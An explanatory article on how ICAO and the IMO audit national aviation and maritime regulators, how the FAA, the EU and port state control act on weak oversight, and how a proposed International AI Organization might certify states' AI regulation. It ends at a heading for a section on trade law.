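# ICAO and IMO audits of national regulators as templates for AI governance

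## How do ICAO and the IMO audit a government?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) are the United Nations agencies that set common rules for civil aviation and merchant shipping. Governments, not the agencies, write these rules into national law and enforce them on the airlines they license and the ships that fly their flags. Aviation officials call this work safety oversight. A government that neglects it endangers people far outside its borders, because its airliners land at foreign airports and its tankers pass foreign coasts. Both agencies therefore send teams of auditors to check on governments.

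Researchers in AI governance took an interest in these audits because a powerful AI model that one country regulates badly could harm people in many others. In 2023 Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organization that would certify how well states regulate AI, much as ICAO and the IMO examine regulators of aircraft and ships.

### ICAO's audits of aviation regulators

ICAO's rules are in the technical annexes to the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international civil aviation. ICAO launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) in January 1999, amid widespread concern that many states were supervising their airlines poorly. The first audits covered only three annexes, on personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO expanded the audits to every annex related to safety and began visiting about 40 states a year, so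 that each member would be audited at least once by the end of 2010.

That fixed rota was expensive and burdened states with repetitive audits. Since January 2013 ICAO has used "continuous monitoring" instead. States report on their oversight all the time through an online platform, and ICAO decides whom to visit next based on earlier results, air traffic volume and progress on known problems. An audit of a whole system takes roughly two weeks on site. ICAO audits large powers too, including China and the United States in 2024.

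ICAO auditors look for eight "critical elements" that every oversight system should have. The table lists each element with its average score across 159 states, in per cent, from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

| Critical element | What the state must have or do | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
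| 2. Operating regulations | Detailed national rules in line with ICAO's annexes | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system and functions | A regulator with defined duties, enough staff and enough money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Minimum qualifications and regular training for technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, procedures and equipment for inspectors, and guidance for industry | 63.8 | 71.7 |
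| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks on people and firms before they may operate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections of those who already hold a licence or certificate | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely correction of known problems, by enforcement if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

ICAO groups the first five elements as "establishment" (what a state has to set up) and the last three as "implementation" (what the state does with it). The auditors apply them across eight subject areas: legislation, the organisation of the aviation authority, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes.

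ICAO audits governments using a list of protocol questions, each belonging to one critical element and one subject area. The 2020 edition, which ICAO used for audits from 2022 to 2024, contained 790 questions. A newer edition, published in 2024, applies to activities that started after 1 July 2025. It puts questions about state safety programmes (a government's arrangements for managing aviation risk) into a separate area, but ICAO made the starting date for those questions depend on trials.

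The auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. Questions about the oversight of aircraft design, for instance, do not apply to a state with no aircraft manufacturers. The state must prove that it complies, and if the auditors cannot get enough evidence, they issue a finding and mark the question not satisfactory.

To close a finding, the state draws up a corrective action plan, fixes every deficiency the finding describes and submits evidence, which ICAO must verify. ICAO's experts can often check evidence about laws, policies and written procedures from headquarters. It is harder to judge remotely whether inspectors actually carry out their inspections, so ICAO sends a validation mission to the country. Between visits, ICAO can also issue a mandatory information request, and a state that answers late or incompletely risks a new finding.

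ICAO acts faster when a state lets an airline, or another holder of an official approval, keep operating below the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. It declares a significant safety concern and sends the technical details to the state's own aviation authority and to all other member governments, so that each can take the measures it considers necessary. ICAO itself takes no measures against the airlines. It tells the public that a significant safety concern is a judgement on the authority's supervision and does not necessarily mean that a given airline is unsafe. For information on the safety of particular airlines, it refers travellers to the advisories of national or regional authorities.

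Governments can see more of the audit results than the public can. On the online platform, every member state can read the others' audit reports, individual findings and significant safety concerns, under a code of conduct that restricts their use to improving safety. For the public, ICAO publishes an interactive page of audit results on its website and a report every three years that mostly gives averages by region and subject.

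### The score, and how far to trust it

ICAO condenses the answers into one percentage, which it calls effective implementation (EI):

EI (%) = (number of satisfactory protocol questions ÷ number of applicable protocol questions) × 100

If 700 of the questions apply to a state and the auditors mark 480 of them satisfactory, its EI is 480 ÷ 700, or 68.6 per cent. If the state then fixes 35 deficiencies and ICAO verifies the evidence, the count rises to 515 and the score to 73.6 per cent.

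In this example, every question is worth one seventh of a percentage point, whatever its subject. The state could have earned its five extra points by tidying up its training records and procedure manuals, or by starting to inspect airlines that nobody had inspected for years. The overall score doesn't show which of these it did, though the difference would matter a great deal to passengers.

On the recommendation of an expert group, ICAO added two narrower scores that use the same formula. One covers only the questions on implementation, elements six to eight. The other covers only "priority" questions, those with a significant effect on operational safety. If 100 of the 700 questions were priority ones, two states could both have an overall EI of 68.6 per cent even though one had failed 10 priority questions and the other 60. Their priority scores would be 90 and 40 per cent. ICAO says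 that a low priority score can indicate an elevated risk of significant safety concerns, and that a state with one should correct its deficiencies urgently.

There is also some sign that states tailor their work to the audit. In air navigation services, ICAO found that regulators often write their inspectors' guidance to mirror the protocol questions, although inspectors need to know what to verify and how. Any audit that uses questions known in advance probably encourages this.

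### Results to the end of 2024

The average effective implementation (EI) score was 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024, up from 62.47 per cent ten years earlier. According to ICAO, 86 member states have a score of 75 per cent or higher.

In the table, the five elements that a state can largely establish on paper and by hiring rose by an average of 9.6 points, while the three that involve using its powers rose by only 3.7. Resolution of safety issues, the weakest element in 2024, rose by just two points in a decade. The gap between having powers and using them is widest in western and central Africa, where laws have improved a lot but states are much weaker at getting an airline or an airport to fix a known fault. States there averaged 82.6 per cent for primary legislation and 35.7 per cent for resolving safety issues.

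ICAO calls the lack of sufficient personnel the main obstacle to effective oversight. It finds that 45 per cent of states do not ensure their authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified people, partly because industry pays better. About 40 per cent have no working procedure for escalating penalties, from fines to suspensions, when an airline fails to correct a deficiency in time. Of the subject areas, airworthiness scored highest at 82.5 per cent and accident investigation lowest at 56.1 per cent. More than half of states lack a properly independent investigation authority.

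States do not always keep their gains. Comparing each state's latest audit with the one before, ICAO found that scores rose in 50 cases, by 20.8 points on average, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3 points. ICAO takes this balance as evidence that its audits have a positive effect. That may be right, but a fall in 44 per cent of repeat audits is hard to reconcile with steady progress. A score can also fall because a regulator has lost its inspectors or because ICAO has revised its questions between audits, and the totals do not separate these causes. The states ICAO revisits are not a random sample either, because it chooses which states to audit partly by risk.

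By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members, and those 187 are responsible for overseeing 99 per cent of international air traffic. The other six had never been audited: Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. Afghanistan and Iraq had received only document reviews, which do not by themselves produce a score. ICAO has a roster of 114 qualified auditors and depends on governments to nominate and lend many of them. States asked to postpone visits ten times between 2022 and 2024. Under ICAO's current manual, its response to such requests can escalate from a mandatory information request to a significant safety concern.

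ICAO has only thin evidence on the most important question, whether better audit scores mean fewer crashes. A chart in its report compares the actual number of fatal accidents each year from 1975 to 2024, which has fallen, with a projection. ICAO made the projection by applying the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to each year's traffic. For recent years, the projection is far higher than the actual number of accidents.

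The gap between the curves is real progress, but the chart does not show how much of it the audits caused. The projection assumes that without them the accident rate would never have fallen below its lowest level before 1999. Aircraft and navigation technology also improved over the same period, and ICAO itself lists technology among the causes. Nearly every state joined the programme, so there is no obvious group of unaudited states for comparison. The chart also gives only worldwide totals, so it cannot show whether states with high audit scores have fewer accidents than states with low ones. Testing that would require comparing scores and accident rates state by state, adjusting for traffic, wealth and the age of fleets.

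ICAO advises states that cannot staff a full regulator to share one. A state may delegate tasks to a regional safety oversight organisation or to another state, and small countries can pool their accident investigators in the same way. A state that delegates remains legally responsible and still needs enough staff of its own to deal with whoever does the work. ICAO also intends donors and other providers of assistance to use the audit results to direct their help to the areas where a state is weakest.

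### IMO's audits of maritime administrations

The IMO began auditing its members a few years after ICAO did. The audits were voluntary when they started in 2006, according to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*. They became compulsory on 1 January 2016, after member states amended the main treaties on safety at sea, pollution, seafarers' training, load lines, tonnage and collisions to require each party to accept them. The compulsory version is called the IMO Member State Audit Scheme (IMSAS).

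The IMO audits governments against its Instruments Implementation Code, or III Code, which groups a government's duties by role. One part covers duties common to every role, such as passing legislation and reporting to the IMO. A flag state is responsible for the ships on its register. It surveys and certifies them, or supervises the outside organisations that do so on its behalf, and it certifies seafarers and investigates accidents. A coastal state provides search and rescue, charts, weather warnings, and lights and buoys along its shores. A port state's duties include taking in ships' waste and controlling the loading of dangerous cargo, and it may inspect foreign ships that call there. Many governments have all three roles, and the auditors examine each one that applies.

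The IMO's assembly revised the procedure in a resolution adopted on 3 December 2025 (IMO, 2025). Governments nominate experienced officials as auditors, and the IMO's Secretary-General checks their competence and assembles a team. Once appointed, auditors act for the IMO and must be independent of their own government. The state under audit must agree to the members of the team, and it signs a memorandum with the IMO that sets the scope of the visit. The model memorandum allows the state to cancel on one month's notice, but cancelling would not release it from its treaty duty to be audited.

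On site, the team interviews staff, reads documents and watches officials at work. It takes samples rather than testing every obligation, so an area without findings may still have problems. The auditors record a breach of a mandatory requirement in a treaty or the III Code as a *finding*, and a shortcoming under a non-mandatory part of the Code as an *observation*. In the IMO's model report on an imaginary state called Zenith, the state's failure to bring its law into line with some treaty amendments is a finding, and its lack of an overall strategy covering all the agencies involved is an observation.

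Within 90 days of receiving the agreed interim report, the state must submit a corrective action plan that gives the root cause of each finding, the remedy and a target date. It should complete the work within three years of the audit. The IMO then follows up, normally by examining documents, and sends a team back or holds a remote audit if the documents are not enough. If the state and the auditors cannot agree on a finding, both opinions go into an annex to the final report.

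The interim report stays confidential between the state, the audit team and the Secretary-General. Other member governments receive the final report, the executive summary, the corrective action plan and the later progress reports, though the state can ask the IMO to remove sensitive information first. The state writes the progress reports itself, and the IMO circulates them without checking them. The public may read any of these documents only if the audited state agrees. The IMO issues anonymous summaries more widely, which collect findings, root causes and remedies from batches of audits. The six it issued between 2017 and 2023 drew on 82 audits.

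The IMO has completed its first compulsory cycle, in which it audited 168 member states, or 94 per cent of the membership. It uses the results to direct technical assistance, such as training, visits from experts and opportunities for officials to observe audits of other countries. States can get help both before and after an audit.

The second cycle begins in July 2027 and will bring the scheme closer to ICAO's. States will keep their information up to date on an online platform, and the IMO will audit each of them at least once every nine years. It will group members by the date of their last audit and, within each group, start with those that have the most unverified corrective actions. Audit reports will include a percentage for effective implementation. For the first time, the public will be able to see some results without the state's consent, in a graphic that shows how far each audited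 state has implemented the III Code.

The IMO will give a shorter audit to a state that averages at least 70 per cent across three measures: the share of treaty obligations it appears to meet, the share of its corrective actions that are complete, and the share of its questionnaire answers that indicate compliance. A state with 80, 60 and 75 per cent would average 71.7 per cent and qualify, even though two in five of its corrective actions were unfinished. States supply most of the underlying information themselves, so the reliability of the average will depend heavily on how thoroughly the IMO verifies it.

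Neither body issues a pass or a certificate after an audit. ICAO gives a state a percentage and a list of findings but sets no pass mark, and the IMO's 70 per cent mark determines only the length of the next visit. Other governments decide whether a state's oversight is good enough for its airlines to land or its ships to dock without extra checks.

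## What happens to a state whose oversight is found wanting?

Other governments' power to act against a state with inadequate aviation oversight starts with Article 33 of the Chicago Convention. Each member must accept the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that another member issues, as long as the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A Thai airliner can therefore land in Tokyo without a Japanese certificate for the aircraft or Japanese licences for its pilots. If Thailand's requirements fell below the minimum, Japan would no longer have to accept Thai certificates and licences.

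Article 33 mentions the requirements a state sets, not how well it enforces them. Perhaps for that reason, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, cites other provisions when it restricts foreign airlines. Article 6 of the convention lets a state refuse scheduled flights from abroad or attach conditions to them. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the model air transport agreement also lets a country restrict its partner's airlines if the partner does not correct safety problems within a reasonable time.

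### How the United States rates other regulators

The FAA set up IASA in 1992 to judge whether foreign aviation authorities supervise their airlines in line with ICAO's standards on personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. The FAA assesses them against ICAO's eight critical elements, but sends its own inspectors and reaches its own verdict. ICAO's audit findings are one of the factors it considers when deciding which countries to reassess.

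The FAA first assesses a country's aviation regulator after an airline from that country applies to the US Department of Transportation to fly to the United States with its own aircraft and crew, or to join a code-share, in which a US airline puts its flight number on the foreign airline's flight. The department then asks the FAA about the regulator. For countries that already have the better of its two ratings, the FAA analyses the risks at least once a year. A policy notice in the Federal Register (2022) lists the factors the FAA considers, including unresolved ICAO findings, inspections of parked aircraft, complaints from other regulators and the time since its last assessment.

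The visit takes about a week. A team leader, specialists in flight operations and maintenance, and an aviation lawyer work through a checklist with local officials and examine a sample of records. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) explains that they may also visit an airline, but only to see how the regulator deals with it. If they find breaches, the FAA invites the authority to "final discussions", where the two sides go through each finding, record whether it is still open and sign the result. The FAA publishes a rating only after these discussions. The FAA visited Costa Rica in October 2018 and discussed the results in February 2019, before lowering the country's rating.

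The FAA puts a country in Category 1 only if it meets ICAO's standards in all eight elements, and in Category 2 if it fails in even one. Unlike ICAO's percentage score, the FAA's rating therefore does not let strengths offset weaknesses. A country with excellent laws and well-trained inspectors who never make airlines fix faults could score well above the world average at ICAO and still be in Category 2.

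Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country that already fly to the United States may continue at their current level, with closer FAA inspection, but may not expand or change their services. If the country has no existing US flights, its airlines may not start any. Both restrictions have an exception for wet leases (hiring an aircraft with its crew) from a US airline or an authorised airline of a Category 1 country. The country's airlines also may not enter new code-shares with US airlines. The rating does not affect domestic flights or flights to third countries.

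The FAA's scheme originally had three grades, but in 2000 the agency merged the lowest, "unacceptable", into Category 2. In 2013 it began to remove countries from the list after four years without US flights, code-shares or significant contact with the FAA. In 2022 it cut that period to two years, after finding that its information became unreliable sooner than it had assumed. It also began to raise concerns informally before a reassessment. It now holds a country's US flights and code-shares at their current level once it has notified the regulator of a reassessment, so airlines can be kept from expanding those services before the FAA reaches a verdict.

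The latest ratings in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) date from 18 April 2025. As of mid-November 2026, the FAA had not updated its results page since April 2025, according to EconoTimes' *FAA's Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026). Four of the list's 84 entries are in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and the joint authority of six Eastern Caribbean states. ICAO had never audited Dominica, one of those six states, by the end of 2024.

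### The European blacklist

The European Union can respond more harshly. Under Regulation 2111/2005, the European Commission can ban a single airline, or every airline that a given state has certified, from flying to, from or over the EU. A committee of aviation safety experts from the member states advises it. According to the Commission's *EU Air Safety List*, the committee normally meets two or three times a year and has special procedures for emergencies. The Commission also lists airlines that have never flown to Europe, to warn Europeans who might fly with them elsewhere.

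The Local's *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why* (2026) reported that the 48th update of the EU's list of banned airlines, published in June 2026, included 126 airlines because of weak oversight in 16 countries. Those countries include Nepal, Tanzania, Libya and Armenia. The Commission also listed 22 Russian airlines, and six from other countries for their own safety failings.

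The same update ended a twenty-year ban on all airlines from Kyrgyzstan, which the Commission had imposed in its first list in 2006. The Kyrgyz regulator had recently suspended the operating certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to end the ban, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). Suspending certificates is the kind of enforcement that ICAO finds weakest around the world.

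The United States and the EU both measure countries against ICAO's standards, but they sometimes disagree, and ICAO has no power to reconcile their decisions. Suriname was in Category 1 on the American list of April 2025, while the EU banned all its airlines in June 2026. Bangladesh was in Category 2 but was not among the 16 countries on the EU's list. The lists may differ partly because they are 14 months apart and partly because the FAA focuses more narrowly on flights that concern the United States.

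### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

ICAO inspected Thailand in January 2015, when tourism was growing fast and the regulator was struggling to keep up. Thailand was below the world average in all eight areas ICAO audits, according to AirlineRatings' *Thailand expects aviation boost after removal of safety red flag*. On 20 March, ICAO designated a significant safety concern and told other governments, but not yet the public.

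Japan reacted within days by blocking new flights from Thailand, and South Korea considered doing the same. Existing flights continued. The Jakarta Post's *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety bans new flights* (2015) named NokScoot, Thai AirAsia X and Asia Atlantic among the airlines that had to cancel planned flights. In June, after the Thai regulator missed a deadline to resolve the problems, ICAO put a red flag against Thailand on its public website.

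The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December 2015. It cited a shortage of technical officers and problems certifying airlines to carry hazardous goods, according to The Star's *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). Thai Airways had stopped flying directly to the United States shortly before, so there was no existing service that the rules would have allowed to continue, and Thai airlines could not start a new one. The European Commission also examined Thailand but decided against a ban.

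Thailand split its aviation department and set up a new regulator in October 2015. British experts began helping the regulator in April 2016 (Flight Safety Foundation, *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'*, 2017). It made the airlines recertify, and by October 2017 eleven had new certificates. Twelve others were still barred from international flights, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, quoted in *Airfinance Journal* (2017).

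ICAO inspected Thailand again from 20 to 27 September 2017 and lifted the country's red flag on 6 October. Thai Airways shares rose nearly 8 per cent before settling at a gain of just over 5 per cent, according to the Bangkok Post's *Prayut*. Airlines revived their plans for new routes to Japan and South Korea.

The FAA restored Thailand's Category 1 rating in April 2025, seven and a half years after ICAO lifted its most urgent warning. Thailand had hoped to regain the rating in 2018. The FAA requires a state to meet the minimum in all eight elements, and clearing the ICAO warning did not establish that Thailand did.

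### Mexico and the price of a downgrade

The FAA reassessed Mexico's regulator between October 2020 and February 2021 and found that it fell short of ICAO's minimum standards in several areas (*Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment*). Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. Just as travel was recovering from the pandemic, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States, their main foreign market, while their American competitors could. US airlines also had to take their flight numbers off Mexican-operated flights, so Aeromexico lost passengers who booked through its partner Delta.

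The airlines suffered for failings in a government office they did not run. That is unfair to a well-managed airline, but it gives a country's most influential aviation companies a reason to demand a better regulator.

In 2026 Mexico faced the threat of a second downgrade. The FAA identified 21 shortcomings, and Mexico had until December to correct them or its airlines could lose the right to add US flights (The Rio Times, *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety*, 2026). The country kept Category 1 in the meantime, with a final ruling due in February 2027 (El Imparcial, *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea*, 2026). To avert the downgrade, the government gave its regulator more money and 100 new employees (airliners.de, *FAA-Herabstufung*). The hiring addressed what ICAO considers the main obstacle to good oversight worldwide, a lack of staff. But Mexico had regained its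 rating just three years earlier, which suggests that the first round of reforms did not last.

Sometimes the prospect of new routes gives a state a reason to improve its oversight. *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System* (Comoglio, 2026) describes a five-day FAA audit that Kazakhstan needed to pass before its flag carrier, Air Astana, could fly to the United States.

### Russia and the limits of exclusion

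The FAA has downgraded important and friendly countries. Israel was in Category 2 from 2008 to 2012, and India from January 2014 until 2015. Both wanted more access to the American market, and both regained Category 1. Russia was a much harder case after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

Western sanctions required leasing companies to take back hundreds of airliners from Russian airlines. Russia kept most of the aircraft and added them to its own register, although many were still registered abroad. Bermuda, where a large share of them were registered, suspended their airworthiness certificates in March 2022 because it could no longer supervise them. In April the EU banned 21 Russian airlines, including Aeroflot, for knowingly flying in breach of international safety standards. Aviación al Día's *EU adds 21 Russian airlines to its blacklist* (2022) reports that the EU's transport commissioner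 insisted this was a technical decision and not another sanction. The FAA lowered Russia's safety rating the same month. AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating* notes that the FAA gave no specific reasons beyond saying that Russia did not meet ICAO's standards.

By then the EU and the United States had already closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, so these decisions stopped no flights. Russian airlines kept their large domestic network, which foreign governments cannot restrict, and Russia planned to resume flights to 52 countries it considered friendly. More than four years later, its airlines were still on the European list. A downgrade encourages reform by offering a way back into a market, but Russia had little to gain from reforming while sanctions would still keep its airlines out.

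### Do downgrades improve oversight?

The FAA's main evidence that its assessments improve oversight is a comparison over time. Its first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities it examined, whereas by 2022, 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1. But the two groups differ, because the FAA has removed inactive countries from its list since 2013 and adds new ones only when one of their airlines wants access to the American market. Regulators in such countries may well be better than average to begin with. ICAO was also auditing these countries for much of that time, and the FAA's figures do not separate the effect of those audits from the effect of its own assessments.

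A better test would compare how ICAO scores changed after the FAA's decision in downgraded countries and in similar countries that it did not downgrade. It could also compare passenger traffic in the same way. Without such a test, the case rests mostly on episodes like those in Thailand, Mexico and Kyrgyzstan, where governments openly acted to escape a restriction.

Publicity may add some pressure. In a survey that accompanied the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. But only 12 per cent of travellers check the list before they fly, and survey answers are a poor guide to what people do when a ticket is cheap.

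### Ships: inspection in port

Shipping has no equivalent of Category 2. A poor result in an IMO audit does not by itself keep a country's ships out of any port. Governments inspect the ships instead, under a system called port state control.

A foreign ship in port is under the port state's authority. Inspectors check its certificates and general condition. If they have clear grounds to suspect that the ship does not match its certificates, they inspect it more thoroughly, and they can detain it until the owner has repaired dangerous defects. During detention, the owner pays for repairs and berthing while the ship earns nothing.

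The main maritime safety and pollution treaties also include a rule of "no more favourable treatment", under which a port state must hold ships from countries outside a treaty to the same requirements as ships from countries inside it. A government therefore cannot give its shipowners an advantage in foreign ports by refusing to join. In aviation, Article 33 of the Chicago Convention binds only the convention's members, but nearly every country is a member, so aviation needs such a rule less.

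Port authorities share their results through nine regional agreements, while the US Coast Guard runs its own system. The oldest agreement, the Paris Memorandum of 1982, covers European waters and the North Atlantic. It became known for publishing white, grey and black lists of flags, based on detentions over three years. Its traditional method took a detention rate of 7 per cent as normal and allowed for chance. For a flag with N inspections, the limits were:

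Black list: more than 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93) detentions

White list: fewer than 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93) detentions

With 100 inspections, a flag went on the black list if it had 12 or more detentions and on the white list if it had two or fewer. A flag with five detentions, a rate of 5 per cent, went on the grey list. A flag with the same rate over 1,000 inspections went on the white list, because its good result was less likely to be luck. A flag whose small fleet had only 30 inspections could not reach the white list even with no detentions.

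The lists affected how often ships were inspected. Under the system that the Paris group introduced in 2011, high-risk ships could expect an inspection every five to six months and low-risk ships only every two to three years. A ship qualified as low-risk only if its flag was on the white list and the flag state had undergone an IMO audit, whatever the auditors found. The EU's 2009 directive on port state control also banned ships from EU ports after repeated detentions if their flags were on the grey or black list.

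### The seafarer-training list

The IMO comes closest to certifying states in its work on seafarers' training. Its STCW convention requires governments to report how they train, examine and license crews. Independent experts review each report, and the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee confirms which countries give the convention "full and complete effect". The first list, in December 2000, named 71 countries. A shipping company has good reason to avoid officers from a country not on the list, because other flag states may refuse to recognise the officers' certificates and port inspectors may look at the ship more closely.

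The experts judge mainly from documents, and the list has since grown to well over 100 countries, so a place on it no longer distinguishes a good training system from a mediocre one. The EU sends its own inspectors to maritime academies and authorities abroad rather than relying on the list, and the Commission then decides whether member states may accept a country's certificates. The Commission withdrew recognition from Georgia in 2010 and restored it in 2013. It also warned the Philippines, a far larger supplier of crews, after years of critical inspections. In March 2023 it decided the country had made enough progress to keep its recognition, on which the jobs of about 50,000 Filipino officers on EU-flagged ships depended.

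### Flags that owners can change, or invent

An airline can't easily escape a bad regulator, because it normally gets its operating certificate from the country where it has its main place of business, and its rights to fly abroad usually depend on its nationality. A shipowner, however, can move a vessel to another register without moving the company. The law of the sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but each state sets its own conditions for registration.

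Many states register foreign-owned ships for a fee, a practice that critics call flags of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands account for more than 40 per cent of the world fleet by carrying capacity. Open registers can be well run, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands have long had good records in European ports. But when inspectors become stricter with ships under one weak flag, the owners can switch to another, and a small state that lives on registration fees has little reason to drive them away.

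Some owners of tankers carrying sanctioned oil now use forged certificates or the websites of fake registries to claim the flags of countries that never registered their ships. In April 2025 Estonia stopped the tanker *Kiwala*, which was sailing without a valid flag, and Estonian inspectors found 40 deficiencies. In December 2025 the United States seized the tanker *Skipper* near Venezuela, and Guyana said the ship had been falsely flying the Guyanese flag.

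An audit of Guyana's maritime administration could not have prevented this, because Guyana had no record of the ship and so could not supervise it. Port inspections also often miss such tankers, because the ships avoid strict ports and transfer oil to other vessels at sea. The law of the sea lets a warship board a vessel that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality, but this helps only if a state sends a warship to do it.

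## How would AI proposals use this machinery?

In aviation and shipping, one body audits a government and other governments decide whether to restrict its airlines or ships. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes linking the two steps. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states that regulate AI to an agreed standard, and certified states would restrict trade in AI with uncertified states. The paper is the fullest published design so far for auditing AI regulators in this way. Two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

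The proposal covers civilian AI, which is all AI except systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. It starts with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, on the expectation that governments will agree more easily on threats to public safety than on issues such as privacy. States could still impose stricter rules.

### From national licences to an international certificate

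Countries with leading AI industries would first set up their own national regulators and help other countries build similar ones, while governments and civil society worked out minimum standards. Trager and colleagues sketch one version of those standards, in which every state would have to issue three kinds of licence.

| What needs a licence | Example of a threshold | What the regulator would require |
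|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | More than 10^24 computing operations | Advance details of the training method, data and hardware; an evaluation of the model's risks; safeguards against copying and harmful modification |
| A firm that trains large models | No figure given | Secure systems, compliance with guidance on sharing models, and a good record under earlier licences |
| A large data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre-quality chips | Accounts of all chips bought, strong cybersecurity, reports on customers who train frontier models, and no service to unlicensed firms or projects |

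The two figures are roughly comparable, since 1,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 29 days to perform 10^24. A developer could rent 600 chips from each of two data centres, which would keep both below the threshold. Trager and colleagues foresee this and expect operators' reports on their customers to help expose it. In this example, though, neither operator would need a licence, so neither would have to report. The developer would still need a licence for the model, but the regulator would have to find out about the training some other way.

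The threshold for models would also need regular revision. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models.

The IAIO would then check whether a state had put the standards into law and whether it could reliably enforce them. ICAO's critical elements make a similar distinction. But the IAIO would certify only states in full compliance, so its verdict would be more like the FAA's Category 1 than ICAO's percentage score. The IAIO could also keep a register of where AI chips are and who owns them, so that it would not rely entirely on what states told it.

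The paper leaves the IAIO's legal form open. It could be a UN agency like ICAO, an independent non-profit organisation or a partnership between governments and private bodies. It would not need treaty powers, because countries would enforce its certificates through their own trade laws. The paper suggests keeping powerful states involved by reserving some board seats for those with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology.

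### One country's path to certification

Certified states would refuse AI products if any part of the supply chain was in an uncertified state. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI technology to uncertified states. A certificate would not guarantee access to these exports, since governments also restrict them for other reasons.

Marenia, a hypothetical country, has a data centre with 5,000 chips and a company that sells its AI models abroad. Its parliament copies the international standards into law, but its regulator has six employees, none of whom can check whether the company trained a model on the hardware it declared. The IAIO finds the law adequate but refuses the certificate because enforcement is inadequate.

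Certified states stop buying the company's models. A carmaker there that used a Marenian model to design its brakes has to find another supplier or lose its own export markets. The data centre cannot buy new chips. The company now has a strong reason to lobby for a better regulator, as Mexican airlines did when the FAA downgraded their country.

The IAIO sends experts to train Marenia's officials. At the government's request, it also takes over technical monitoring of the company, while Marenia hires inspectors and lawyers who can act on what the monitors find. When the company files a report late, Marenia fines it. The IAIO audits the country again and certifies it, and the other states reopen their markets.

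Something like this has happened in aviation. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO's staff in training Kyrgyz officials, and France, the United Kingdom and Singapore hosted donated courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved its significant safety concern, but the EU kept its ban on Kyrgyz airlines until June 2026. The IAIO's system would avoid such a delay if all certified states followed the IAIO's verdict.

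The monitoring service would be optional. Trager and colleagues argue that it would spare small countries the cost of building a technical agency, keeping it up to date and protecting its data from hackers. It might also reassure trading partners, because the same monitors would apply the same standards in several countries. But only the home state could impose penalties, so a government that ignored the monitors' reports would not qualify for a certificate.

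### Making enforcement a condition

International agreements often suffer from free riding. Every member benefits when others punish a violator, but punishing means losing trade, so each would rather leave it to someone else. As a remedy, the IAIO proposal would, after some lead time, require states to write the import and export restrictions into their own law to be certified.

Suppose a certified state earns $50 billion a year from AI trade with other certified states and $2 billion from trade with Marenia. Without the condition, it earns $52 billion if it ignores Marenia's failings and $50 billion if it enforces the rules. With the condition, a state that keeps trading with Marenia loses its certificate and the $50 billion, so enforcement is by far the cheaper choice. Governments that wanted to spare Marenia would have to act together to change the rules, which is why the paper describes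 the condition as reversing the usual collective-action problem.

The same trade restrictions can also give members a reason to leave. Suppose $40 billion of the $50 billion comes from one very large country, and that country leaves the agreement. A state that stays must then restrict trade with that country as well as Marenia, and keeps only $10 billion. If it leaves too, it can trade with both, for $42 billion. Other members would face similar incentives, and each departure would make staying less attractive.

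Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a few key markets could set off a cascade and reduce the agreement to a weaker version with voluntary enforcement, "if it survived at all". The stronger version would also be harder to start, because governments would have to commit in advance to restrictions that might hurt an ally.

Neither ICAO nor the IMO makes a member's standing depend on whether it punishes others. Japan blocked new Thai flights in 2015 and the EU did not, and neither lost anything at ICAO as a result. The nearest precedent for such a condition is shipping's rule of "no more favourable treatment". According to the proposal, requiring enforcement in domestic law has worked well in parts of maritime regulation, but a government gives up much less by inspecting a foreign ship already in port than by closing its market to a trading partner.

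### Would trade law allow it?

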